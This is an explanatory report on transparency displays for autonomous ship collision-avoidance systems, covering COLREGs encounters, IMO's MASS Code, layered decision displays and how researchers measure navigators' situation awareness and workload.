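# Transparency in autonomous ship collision avoidance and its effects on navigators' situation awareness and workload

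## How a navigator supervises a ship that avoids collisions by itself

An autonomous collision-avoidance system is software that detects when a ship risks colliding with another vessel and plans a change of course or speed to prevent it. Some systems also carry out the change. The navigator, who used to make these judgements, then becomes a supervisor who watches the system and may accept its manoeuvre or take over, from the ship's bridge or a control room ashore. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes how the industry's attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships).

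Supervision protects the ship only if the navigator can tell a good manoeuvre from a bad one in the minutes available. Many designers therefore favour transparency, which means showing the navigator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers have begun to test whether such displays improve navigators' understanding of the situation, and how much mental effort the displays require.

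### Avoiding a collision by hand

Ships at sea follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which governments agreed in 1972 through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The summary in IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* lists separate rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters between vessels in sight of one another. A ship is overtaking when it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind that ship's beam, the line straight out from its side, and it must then keep clear. Under Rule 14, two power-driven ships that meet head-on must both turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When two power-driven ships cross, under Rule 15 the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear. It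 should also avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow.

The ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel, and its action must be early and large enough to take it well clear. The other ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed, which makes it predictable. Rule 17 permits the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to act, and requires it to do so once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. Neither ship is a stand-on vessel when they meet head-on. The same is true when they cannot see each other in fog, where a different rule applies.

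Before any of this matters the navigator has to decide whether a risk of collision exists. The traditional test uses a compass: if the direction to the other ship stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two are heading for the same spot. Instruments turn this into a number, the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the point at which two ships will be nearest each other on their predicted tracks. Let **r** be the position of the target (the other vessel) relative to own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to own ship. If both hold course and speed, the time to CPA is

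t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|.

In an example crossing, own ship heads north at 12 knots. A target four nautical miles further north and four miles to the east heads west, also at 12 knots. It lies 45 degrees off the starboard bow and its bearing does not change. The formula gives a time to CPA of 20 minutes and a distance at CPA of zero. Own ship has the target to starboard, so it must give way. If it turns 40 degrees to starboard after five minutes, the distance at CPA grows to about 1.5 nautical miles and own ship passes behind the target.

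Navigators choose a minimum closest point of approach (CPA) to suit the water and the traffic, because no single distance is safe everywhere. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), a design study from the Norwegian classification society DNV and two universities, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues drew a radar picture in which a target turns red when its predicted CPA falls below the minimum.

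Besides looking out of the window, navigators rely on radar, AIS and ECDIS. Radar measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects its pulses, and a tracking function calculates the target's course, speed and CPA from successive echoes. It works without any cooperation from the other vessel, but after a target turns, the tracker takes a while to settle on the new course. AIS, the automatic identification system, broadcasts each ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Unlike radar, it gives a ship's name and type, but only for vessels that carry it. International rules, restated in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), require it on ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, on cargo ships of 500 and above on other voyages, and on passenger ships of any size, so a small fishing boat may not have it. ECDIS, the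 electronic chart, shows own ship's position and planned route on a map of depths and hazards, so the navigator can see whether there is water to turn into. None of these systems shows what the other ship's navigator intends to do.

### When software plans the manoeuvre

A collision-avoidance system does the same work in roughly the same order. It merges radar, AIS and often camera data into one list of targets, predicts each target's track and computes its CPA. If a target will come too close, the system classifies the encounter and works out own ship's role under the COLREGs. It then searches for a change of course or speed that clears this target without creating a new conflict or putting the ship aground. In the crossing above, it might plan to turn to 040 degrees in five minutes, pass astern of the target and return to the original route.

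The system alerts the supervisor and displays the plan. Some designs then wait for consent, while others start the manoeuvre at a stated time unless the supervisor objects. If a distracted supervisor does not respond, the ship carries on towards the target under the first design and executes the plan under the second, whether or not the plan is sound. An attentive supervisor compares the plan with the traffic and either lets it run or takes the controls. A supervisor who takes over does the same job as an ordinary navigator, but with less time left and without having followed the encounter from the start.

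An early alert depends on a long forecast of what other ships will do, so many of the dangers it warns of will never materialise. A later alert is more accurate but leaves the navigator less time to think. When own ship is the stand-on vessel, the correct plan is to hold course, so the navigator sees no manoeuvre. On a bare display, the navigator cannot tell whether the system has recognised that own ship should stand on or has missed the target.

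How much the navigator does depends on the degree of autonomy. With decision support, the software warns or recommends, and nothing happens until the navigator acts. Under supervised autonomy, the system navigates while the navigator monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Under unsupervised autonomy, nobody is available to intervene. A navigator who approves every decision-support recommendation with one click is in practice doing a supervisor's job, so the first two levels are less distinct than their names suggest.

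In an earlier review of its regulations, IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy: crewed ships with automated processes and decision support, remotely controlled ships with seafarers on board, remotely controlled ships without seafarers on board, and fully autonomous ships. This scale mixes where people are with what they do. A remotely controlled ship may have no autonomy if a person steers it from a desk. IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships uses "modes of operation", which record whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The mode can change during a voyage, so a crew might steer out of harbour by hand and supervise the software in open water.

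A navigator on the bridge can check the screen against the view from the window and feel the ship respond to the helm, whereas one ashore depends entirely on sensors and a data link. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe remote-control centres where operators monitor ships, assist them and take over when necessary, and they cite the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* as an example of the industry's ambitions. One operator may also watch several ships, and may turn to an encounter without having followed how it developed because another vessel needed attention. Under the IMO code, workstations that present alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship, and a ship whose link degrades should if necessary enter a fallback state, a safe condition that its designers have defined in advance.

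The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) is in force but voluntary as of early December 2026. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May, and it applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO wants the people responsible for operating the ship to be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify that its decisions are appropriate, and override it if required. They should always be able and prepared to take over from an autonomous function, with "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. A human master remains responsible in every mode and must be on board if anyone else is; otherwise the master may work from ashore. The code names transparency as a principle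 of system and software design, but it is goal-based and leaves the content of the displays to designers. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), and plans to set up a working group on a trial period for gathering experience with the code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

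### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

People are bad at jobs that require them to always be ready to take over from a machine. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments from several safety-critical fields, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively when needed as automation becomes more reliable and robust.

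A navigator who steers has to keep track of the traffic to make each decision, but one who supervises can lose track of it on many quiet watches without consequence. When the software fails, the supervisor has to work out the traffic situation from scratch while the ships draw closer. The failures that remain in a good system are also likely to occur in unusual encounters, where a human would struggle too.

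More reliable software can make a ship safer even if its supervisor becomes worse at catching errors. In an invented example, a system mishandles one encounter in 100 and its wary supervisor misses a fifth of those errors, so one encounter in 500 goes wrong uncorrected. If the system improves until it mishandles only one encounter in 1,000, but the supervisor grows used to its success and misses three fifths of the errors, the uncorrected errors fall to about one in 1,700 encounters. An engineer who assumed in the safety case that the supervisor would still catch four errors in five would underestimate the risk, predicting one in 5,000.

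The conundrum is a reason to find out how good supervisors are and to help them. One obstacle is that the software's reasoning can be hard to follow. A supervisor who cannot work out why the ship is about to turn has little basis for deciding whether to stop the turn.

### Situation awareness and mental workload in one crossing

Human-factors researchers describe what the supervisor needs as situation awareness (SA). It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The MASS Code's definition has the same three parts, and it covers the condition of the ship's systems as well as the surroundings. (The code also uses the term for the navigation software's own processing of its surroundings. In human-factors research SA belongs to the person.)

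Return to the crossing, and add a small fishing boat without AIS, stopped two miles along the course that the system proposes to take.

At level 1, the supervisor perceives a ship 45 degrees off the starboard bow, on a steady bearing and getting closer. The supervisor also perceives the planned turn to 040 degrees and may notice the fishing boat. At level 2, the supervisor understands that there is a risk of collision, that own ship must give way, and that a turn to starboard is the right kind of response. At level 3, the supervisor projects that the turn will take own ship about 1.5 miles clear of the target and, some ten minutes later, to the fishing boat.

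A supervisor can fail at any of these levels. They might overlook the boat, see everything but take own ship for the stand-on vessel and so regard a correct manoeuvre as a mistake, or understand the current encounter but fail to project where the new course leads. The supervisor also needs SA of both the traffic and the system. Knowing that the boat is there is not enough to decide whether to intervene, because if the system has detected it, a second small turn may already be part of the plan. If the system has not detected it, the supervisor has about ten minutes from the start of the turn to intervene, less the time the ship needs to respond.

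Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. In this crossing, the supervisor has to identify the target, recall the rule, check the plan against the chart and keep track of the time. This is easy for an experienced officer with one target in open water. With four more ships, a shoal to starboard and a radio call, the same officer may have no capacity left to notice a faint echo ahead. Workload is distinct from SA. A supervisor may understand the encounter fully but be exhausted by the effort, or may feel at ease because they haven't noticed the fishing boat. Researchers measure the two separately, using rating questionnaires for workload and often factual questions during a paused simulation for SA.

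Transparency could raise or lower workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out in their review that added information gives the supervisor more to take in, which may demand extra effort. On the other hand, the supervisor no longer has to work out what the system displays directly. For example, the supervisor can see at a glance from a label that own ship gives way, without having to reason it out. If the system marked every vessel it had detected, the supervisor could spot the error in this crossing, because the fishing boat would have no mark. But the supervisor would need enough attention left to notice that a mark was missing.

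## What transparency means and what a system can show

To make a collision avoidance system transparent, a designer could have it show every vessel it has detected, the planned track, the rule that applies or a confidence score. Whether all of these count as transparency depends on the definition, and researchers do not share one. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, a review of fourteen empirical papers, argues that the variety of definitions makes it hard to draw lessons for design.

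### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

In human-factors research, transparency lets a person see into a machine. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear power plants, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) say an operator should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Van de Merwe and colleagues ask only for what the system is doing, why, and what comes next, which leaves out much of the inner workings. Transparency also depends on who needs the information and when. A log that lets investigators reconstruct a collision a month later makes the system transparent to them, but it does not help the supervisor who had ten minutes to act.

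Engineers in some other fields use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite. In teleoperation, where a person works a machine from a distance, a link is transparent when the operator seems to handle the task directly and forgets the equipment. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency and prefer an older word, "apparency", for the seeing-into kind. In philosophy, *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, similarly separates "reflective transparency", which opens a system to inspection, from "transparency-in-use", in which the user stops noticing a tool.

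A machine can have either property without the other. A navigator may know exactly how a radar tracks its targets but be unable to ignore the radar because it keeps losing them. The same navigator may steer by joystick without thinking about the joystick, yet have no idea how its software works. The two properties also compete for attention, because inspecting a system draws the navigator's attention away from the task the system is being used for.

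Hidden automation is sometimes the better design. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year without the driver needing to see how it works. Their example of a hidden design that failed is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing considered the function fail-safe and left it out of both the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. On two flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the crews struggled against a system they could not identify, and 346 people died.

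Skraaning and colleagues allow that some automation may be hidden. They suggest that MCAS, for instance, might have been safe to hide if it had compared several sensors. They also expect that displaying everything would almost certainly overload operators. The hidden design was dangerous because the pilots turned out to be the backup for a function they had never heard of. On a supervised ship, the navigator is the backup by design, so the plan to avoid a collision has to be visible. The small rudder movements that hold the ship on its new course can probably stay hidden.

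### Disclosing and explaining

Many writers use "explainability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Verhagen's Delft doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. A display that shows "give way" discloses own ship's role. If it adds that this is because the target is crossing from starboard, it also clarifies the role.

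The distinction between transparency and explanation is small in practice, because van de Merwe and colleagues include the "why" in transparency. Their displays show the supervisor the facts that the system used, such as which target it classified as dangerous, but the supervisor has to connect them. An explanation makes those connections explicit and may compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative.

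Skraaning and colleagues report that some computer scientists reserve "transparent" for models that people can interpret as built. Opaque models, such as deep neural networks, need other software to produce an explanation afterwards. This distinction affects what a ship's system can show. A planner that tries out many possible turns and scores each one by its CPA and by the COLREGs has to calculate the CPA and own ship's role along the way, so a display can show them. A neural network that turns sensor data directly into a rudder order may contain nothing that corresponds to "give way". Its display would have to reconstruct a reason, which could be plausible but wrong. Skraaning and colleagues think that operators of such systems may have to settle for a simplified rationale, a compromise they compare to a translucent box.

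### A track, a score and a briefing

A planned track drawn on the electronic chart shows the supervisor what the ship will do next, so it meets part of van de Merwe and colleagues' definition. It has a weaker claim to transparency in decision support, where the track may simply be the system's output. If showing the output were enough, every system that recommends anything would be transparent. In the simulator study *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, for example, the advice was itself a suggested route with waypoints on the chart, and without the route there would have been no advice. A system that carries out its own manoeuvres could turn the ship without showing anyone anything, so its track discloses a decision that would otherwise be hidden, although it does not show the reasons for that decision.

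A confidence score is harder to classify. *When Transparency Fails* describes an experiment on a simple simulated collision-avoidance task in which a decision aid sometimes showed a single confidence measure beside its recommendation. The measure reflected the actual difficulty of the encounter, and the experimenters counted it as a degree of transparency. It gives some indication of how well the system is likely to perform, but a supervisor who reads "70 per cent" learns only to be careful, not what to check. The doubt might be about whether an echo is a ship, whether the target will hold its course, or whether the turn leaves enough room. A score for one of those judgements would come closer to the "why" in the definition.

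The third case is a briefing before the watch, in which an instructor explains how the system chooses its manoeuvres and where it tends to fail. Skraaning and colleagues seem to count this as disclosure, since they cite Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the manual and the training as part of their evidence that the company hid it. A year earlier, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, had used a stricter definition that excludes briefings because it requires the automation to be directly observable in the interface.

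*Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023), a talk to a Norwegian human-factors forum, distinguishes a supervisor's mental model, meaning a general understanding of the system's logic, reliability and limits, from awareness of what the system is doing in the present encounter. A supervisor needs both. A briefing can build the mental model but can't show that the system has just failed to detect a fishing boat. It therefore makes sense to treat briefings as training and keep "transparency" for what the supervisor can see during the encounter. Transparency still depends on training, because a supervisor can't use an orange symbol without having learned what orange means. Experimenters who compare two displays have to give both groups the same briefing, or the comparison will partly measure the training.

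### Sorting by what, why and what next

A designer who has accepted a definition still has dozens of facts that could go on the screen. The best-known scheme for sorting them is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which came out of the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An agent, in this literature, is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, set out three levels:

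- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints that it takes into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those forecasts are.

The SAT levels are modelled on the three levels of SA, so that each kind of information supports the matching kind of awareness. Each level of SA depends on the one below it, since a navigator must perceive a target before understanding it. The SAT levels, however, are independent, so a display may show a forecast without any of the reasoning behind it.

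Chen and colleagues applied the model to a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The level 1 display included the robot's position, its goal, its remaining resources and what it perceived around it. Level 2 added the main motive for its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 added a forecast of its arrival time and resource use, and a further version drew haloes around symbols to mark uncertain information. For a ship in the crossing described earlier, level 1 would include the plan to turn to 040 degrees in five minutes. Level 2 would add that own ship must give way because the target is to starboard. Level 3 would add a forecast that the ships will pass about 1.5 miles apart and a warning that the forecast assumes the target holds its course.

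The scheme's levels can be hard to tell apart, especially when a display shows a plan. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey built six displays for a game in which an aiming agent helps the player shoot down missiles. One display drew a line through the targets in the order the agent would aim at them. Chen and colleagues put plans at level 1, but Daronnat and colleagues assigned this display to level 3 because it showed what the agent would do next. They also described it as explaining why the agent was moving in a particular direction, which sounds like level 2.

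The confusion comes from the phrase "what it will do next", which can mean either what the agent intends or what it expects to result. A planned turn is an intention, the resulting CPA is a forecast, and a track with times marked along it is both. Skraaning and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across displays based on the model, including some from the laboratory that developed it. Two experiments that report an effect of "level 3" may therefore have tested quite different information.

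### Sorting by stage of processing

For ships, Van de Merwe and colleagues chose another scheme, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. That paper sought a principled way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its model divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer might fully automate acquiring information but leave selecting a decision to a person.

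In his 2023 talk, van de Merwe asked which information from each of the same four stages the system should disclose to its supervisor. He also renamed the stages to suit ships. Condition detection produces a set of detected objects, condition analysis uses these to assess the risks, action planning produces a planned manoeuvre, and action control carries it out.

Sorting by stage is practical because each group of information corresponds to a place where the system can go wrong. If the system has missed a vessel, the error shows in the list of detected objects. If it has detected the vessel but misjudged own ship's role, the error shows in the risk picture. Sorting by stage also clarifies the vague confidence score, because a designer has to decide whether the score applies to the detection, the analysis or the plan.

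### From navigators' work to an order of layers

The model provided categories of information, but the researchers still had to determine what belonged in each. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they drew on the COLREGs and a goal-directed task analysis with 11 navigators, whom they observed and interviewed at work. In a goal-directed task analysis, the analyst starts from a person's goals, then asks what decisions each goal requires and what information each decision requires. Sharma had earlier used this method in interviews with seven experienced navigators to find out what they need to know for good SA.

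To keep clear of a crossing ship, a navigator must decide, among other things, whether own ship gives way. That decision requires the other ship's relative bearing, heading and vessel type. When a system makes the decision, a supervisor has to judge whether it is correct, and so needs to know what bearing, heading and vessel type the system is using. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded from the analysis that a supervisor needs insight into the system's information processing as well as its manoeuvres.

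The resulting list covered everything a supervisor might need but did not specify how much to show, or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues thought that showing the whole list at once would probably overload the supervisor, while showing single items would leave the reasoning unclear. They therefore grouped the items into transparency layers and asked what a supervisor would want to know at a minimum.

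The researchers concluded that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, so the first layer shows the decision and the planned actions. To find out why the system made that decision, the supervisor can work backwards through the model to the analysis and then to the input data. The last stage, action implementation, has no layer of its own because the system only executes the actions there and processes no information. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), in which the researchers adapted the four-stage model to ships, also describes a minimum layer with further layers that reveal the reasoning.

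Van de Merwe and colleagues base this order on an argument they present as plausible about what supervisors are likely to want. It suits someone who has little time and has just turned to an unfamiliar encounter. One can also argue for showing the raw traffic first, so that navigators have to form a view of it before learning what the system proposes. If they start from the plan, they may look only for reasons to accept it. But starting from the traffic takes longer, and an officer who has to work out every encounter from scratch is hardly supervising the system.

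### A head-on encounter, layer by layer

To illustrate the layers, van de Merwe and colleagues drew a radar screen with own ship in the centre and another ship approaching head-on. They then drew the same moment twice more, adding information each time.

The first picture contains only the decision layer. A line ahead of own ship shows its planned track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps, and the letters "GW" show that the plan is to give way. Text at the side lists the current and next actions, including speed. The supervisor learns from this that the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

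A supervisor can already start to question the plan. Starboard is the right direction under Rule 14, but twelve degrees is a small turn, and the COLREGs require alterations large enough for the other ship to notice readily. Whether the turn leaves enough room depends on figures that the first layer does not contain. Suppose both ships are making 12 knots and are six nautical miles apart when own ship turns. They will be closest about 15 minutes later. If the target holds its course, they will pass only about 0.6 nautical miles apart, which could be uncomfortably tight. If the target also turns to starboard, as the rule requires, and does so by 12 degrees, the distance doubles to about 1.25 nautical miles, which could be comfortable.

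"GW" could also mislead in a head-on encounter, because it suggests that the other ship will stand on, when neither ship does. The supervisor therefore needs to know how the system has classified the encounter.

The second picture provides that information by adding the analysis layer. The system has singled out two targets. The red one is on a collision course and is labelled "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. The system has also taken the orange one into account because it matters during the avoidance manoeuvre, although it is not the immediate danger. An indicator around own ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre within the next six minutes. Tables at the side give more details of the targets and list the factors the system used to choose a safe speed.

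With this layer, the supervisor can work out many of the reasons for the turn. For example, if the orange ship lies to starboard, its position may explain why the system chose 12 degrees rather than 30. A supervisor who would have preferred the larger turn can check the indicator to see whether there was room for it.

The third picture adds the input data. Every target that the system has detected now has a green circle and an initial classification, and the tables show the status of the sensors. This layer would reveal the missed fishing boat from the earlier crossing, because an echo without a circle is one that the system has not detected. In the first two pictures, an unmarked echo could also be a vessel that the system has examined and found harmless. However, the added data makes the screen fuller, and the supervisor can see the most basic kind of error, a missed target, only in the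 layer they reach last.

Applying the SAT definitions to the same pictures gives a noticeably different arrangement:

| On the display | Ship layer | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| 12-degree turn and "GW" label | First: decision | 1: plans and intentions |
| Track over the next 18 minutes | First: decision | 1 or 3: a plan and a forecast |
| Red and orange targets | Second: analysis | 2 or 3: reasoning that uses a predicted CPA |
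| Room to manoeuvre | Second: analysis | 2: constraints |
| Circles on all detected targets | Third: input data | 1: what the agent perceives, as on the robot mule's display |
| Sensor status | Third: input data | 1: current state |

The main disagreement is over where input data belongs. The robot mule's display put what the agent perceives at the most basic level, while the ship's puts it last. "Low transparency" may therefore not refer to the same information in experiments from the two traditions.

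The ship layers also don't separate types of information cleanly. Own ship's role under the COLREGs comes from analysis, but "GW" (give way) appears in the decision layer because it also shows what the system intends to do. Labels for the type of conflict appear in the second layer for the two important targets and in the third for all the others. A test that adds one layer therefore does not add only one type of information, although this does not make the displays worse to use.

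### How navigators reviewed the displays

Van de Merwe and colleagues revised the displays several times and then held a workshop with two independent navigators, both with active licences. One had five years of experience and the other 19. They looked at five encounters from a larger set that the researchers had prepared:

- a head-on meeting
- a crossing in which own ship was the stand-on vessel
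- a ship with restricted manoeuvrability overtaking own ship
- a crossing that the system resolved by changing speed alone
- own ship overtaking a slower vessel on the approach to a harbour

The choice was sensible because several of these give the supervisor no turn to see. A change of speed, for example, barely alters the shape of a planned track, so the supervisor has to rely mostly on the labels and text.

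The navigators talked aloud as they interpreted each picture. The researchers asked them to describe how the system would resolve the encounter, not how they would resolve it themselves. This is a good way to test whether people can read a display. For example, a navigator who mistook the orange target for the main danger would reveal a problem with the colours, whatever they thought of the manoeuvre. The final version included the navigators' corrections and suggestions.

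The workshop was a design review with only two reviewers, and it did not measure SA or workload. If a symbol confuses one navigator in five, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will confuse neither of two reviewers. According to the thesis, five navigators took part across the whole development of the interface. If all five examined the symbol, the chance that it confused none of them falls to about a third. Other designers have since built different transparency layers for ships. Those in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* combine labels and diagrams with simulations of the manoeuvre.

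## Situation awareness and workload: measures, and evidence from other fields

To test whether transparent displays help supervisors, researchers must measure SA and workload, which they cannot observe directly. A supervisor may look at a target without taking it in, or appear calm while struggling to keep up. Each measure misses something, and the choice of measure can change an experiment's result. Most early experiments on transparency involved drones, military robots, cars or power plants, so their results apply to ships only by analogy.

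### Testing and rating what a supervisor knows

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley proposed in the 1980s, tests what people know by asking them directly. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the screens and asks factual questions, then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation at that moment. In the crossing with the fishing boat, a level 1 question might be how many vessels are within three miles, a level 2 question might be which ship must give way, and a level 3 question might be how far apart the ships will pass.

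SAGAT's questions have right answers, so it can identify a supervisor who is confident and wrong. But it tests what people remember when they can't see the screen. A supervisor who knows where to find a target's CPA, and looks it up when necessary, may do badly on a question about it. This is a problem for research on transparency because one purpose of displaying information is to save the supervisor from memorising it. A good display could therefore lower SAGAT scores and still leave the supervisor better prepared.

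The opposite error can occur if the questions concern facts that only the transparent display shows. A higher score may then reflect little more than participants' ability to read the display. Practice is another problem. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues point out in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* that a reliable score takes several freezes, but participants soon learn which questions to expect and prepare for them.

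The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids freezes altogether. After the session, people rate statements about three things: the demands on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The usual score is

SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

SART is quick and doesn't interrupt the task, but people can't report what they don't know they missed. A supervisor who never noticed a fishing boat, for example, has no reason to give a low rating. The formula also subtracts demand, which is close to workload, so a more demanding display lowers the SART score even if understanding stays the same. SART is therefore poorly suited to testing whether SA can rise without a change in workload.

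SAGAT and SART can disagree about the same display. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants checked an agent's proposals for a joint mission of helicopters and drones. When the display added symbols for the agent's reasoning, its expected outcomes and its uncertainty, SAGAT scores improved but SART ratings did not. The reviewers suggest that SART may be closer to a measure of confidence in one's own SA. If so, the participants knew more without feeling better informed, and an experimenter using only SART would have missed the benefit. On a ship's bridge, a display that made navigators feel better informed without improving their knowledge would be worse, because they would have less reason to look again.

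### Measuring effort

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task they have just finished on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and the simplest overall score is the average of the six ratings.

Averaging the scales can hide the change a researcher is looking for. If a display raises mental demand by 30 points and leaves the other five scales unchanged, the overall score rises by only 5. The score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with thinking. In a robot experiment from the same review, most of the increase came from the physical demand scale. The experimenters concluded that participants had counted reading the display's extra text as physical work.

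The NASA-TLX is also given after the task, because stopping to make six ratings would disrupt it. A watch with two minutes of very high workload might then get the same rating as one with steady, moderate workload. In a US Army experiment with 24 aviators, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*) therefore added a single workload rating every 30 seconds. These ratings can catch a peak, but they give participants an extra task.

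Eye trackers record where people look, how long their gaze rests on each spot (a fixation) and how wide their pupils are, but not whether they understand what they are looking at. Long fixations often accompany hard thinking, but they may only mean that there is more to read. Pupils widen with effort, but also in dim light. To account for this, Vogl and colleagues recorded each aviator at rest in front of both displays before the test. On a dark bridge, a fuller and therefore brighter screen could narrow the navigator's pupils and mask a rise in effort.

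Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen with mental effort, while alpha waves further back tend to weaken, and a common workload index compares the two. Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, used EEG on 26 mariners in a bridge simulator that reproduced a collision in the Dover Strait. Thirteen kept watch alone, and the other 13 had a lookout who reported every target. The mariners without a lookout had higher EEG indices of workload and stress and a lower index of attention. The experiment shows that EEG can work on a simulated bridge, but its results are a poor guide to the effects of displays, because a lookout takes over the searching as well as supplying information.

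Eye and brain recordings continue throughout a task, so they can show when effort peaked, but not what it was for. A supervisor deciphering a cluttered screen could produce the same reading as one working out where the traffic will be in ten minutes. A higher reading isn't always a bad sign, because workload ought to rise if a display draws a drowsy supervisor's attention back to the traffic.

### Can SA rise without extra workload?

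Van de Merwe and colleagues give reasons to expect that transparency will improve SA. They also give a reason to fear that it will add to workload, and a way this increase might be avoided. Supervisors could then have better SA without more workload, which the reviewers call a potential "free lunch".

If the system shows nothing of its workings, the supervisor must infer from the ship's behaviour what the system has detected and what it will do next. They must also hold several facts in memory while looking for the next one. A display that presents those facts together should remove much of this work and so raise SA.

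This assumes that the supervisor reads the display. It is also more convincing for SA of the system than for SA of the traffic, because someone who looks only at the circles around detected targets may pay less attention to an echo without a circle.

The second premise is that mental capacity is limited and that more information takes more effort to process. The supervisor has to find each new item, interpret it and relate it to the rest. If this draws on the same capacity as watching the traffic, a full display could overload the supervisor. SA might then fall, which could cancel the benefit of the extra information.

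The third premise is that good design can offset the workload added by new information. The net change in workload is roughly the effort of finding and interpreting the information, minus the effort of working it out unaided. Reading a "GW" label takes less effort than working out own ship's role, but finding the same label in a long table on a second screen might take more effort than the label saves.

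The amount of information displayed is therefore a poor guide to how much it burdens the operator. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated convoy while an agent recommended route changes. Access to the agent's reasoning did not increase overall workload in either experiment, but people became more complacent when the display also included information that was ambiguous to them. In the second experiment, participants reported lower mental demand when the reasoning was displayed, but their situation awareness did not improve.

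The weakest point is the assumption that the display saves effort. It saves none for a supervisor who never tried to follow the system on a bare display, or for one who still works out own ship's role independently to check the label. The full saving goes to the supervisor who accepts "GW" without checking, who is also the most likely to miss an error. However, checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. If the label adds "crossing from starboard", one look at the radar is enough to confirm it. Some saving is therefore plausible even for a careful supervisor, but it is smaller than a comparison between reading the label and working out the role suggests.

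### Seventeen experiments before the ship studies

Evidence on this argument accumulated slowly. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, found five experiments that varied transparency. Transparency did not seem to affect workload. Only one of the five experiments measured SA, which improved when the display showed the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed the uncertainty of those outcomes.

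For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 in safety-critical fields. They narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 papers, the earliest from 2014. About half were military, and none involved ships.

Nine of the 17 studies measured SA. Five found an improvement on at least one measure or in at least one experiment, and the other four found no effect. None found that SA fell. The evidence for improvement is weaker than this count suggests, because two of the five studies came from one team studying the same kind of drone task. In both, participants reported better SA when a drone's display showed changes to its flight path. Two more had mixed results: the helicopter and drone experiment, where only SAGAT scores improved, and the nuclear experiments described below.

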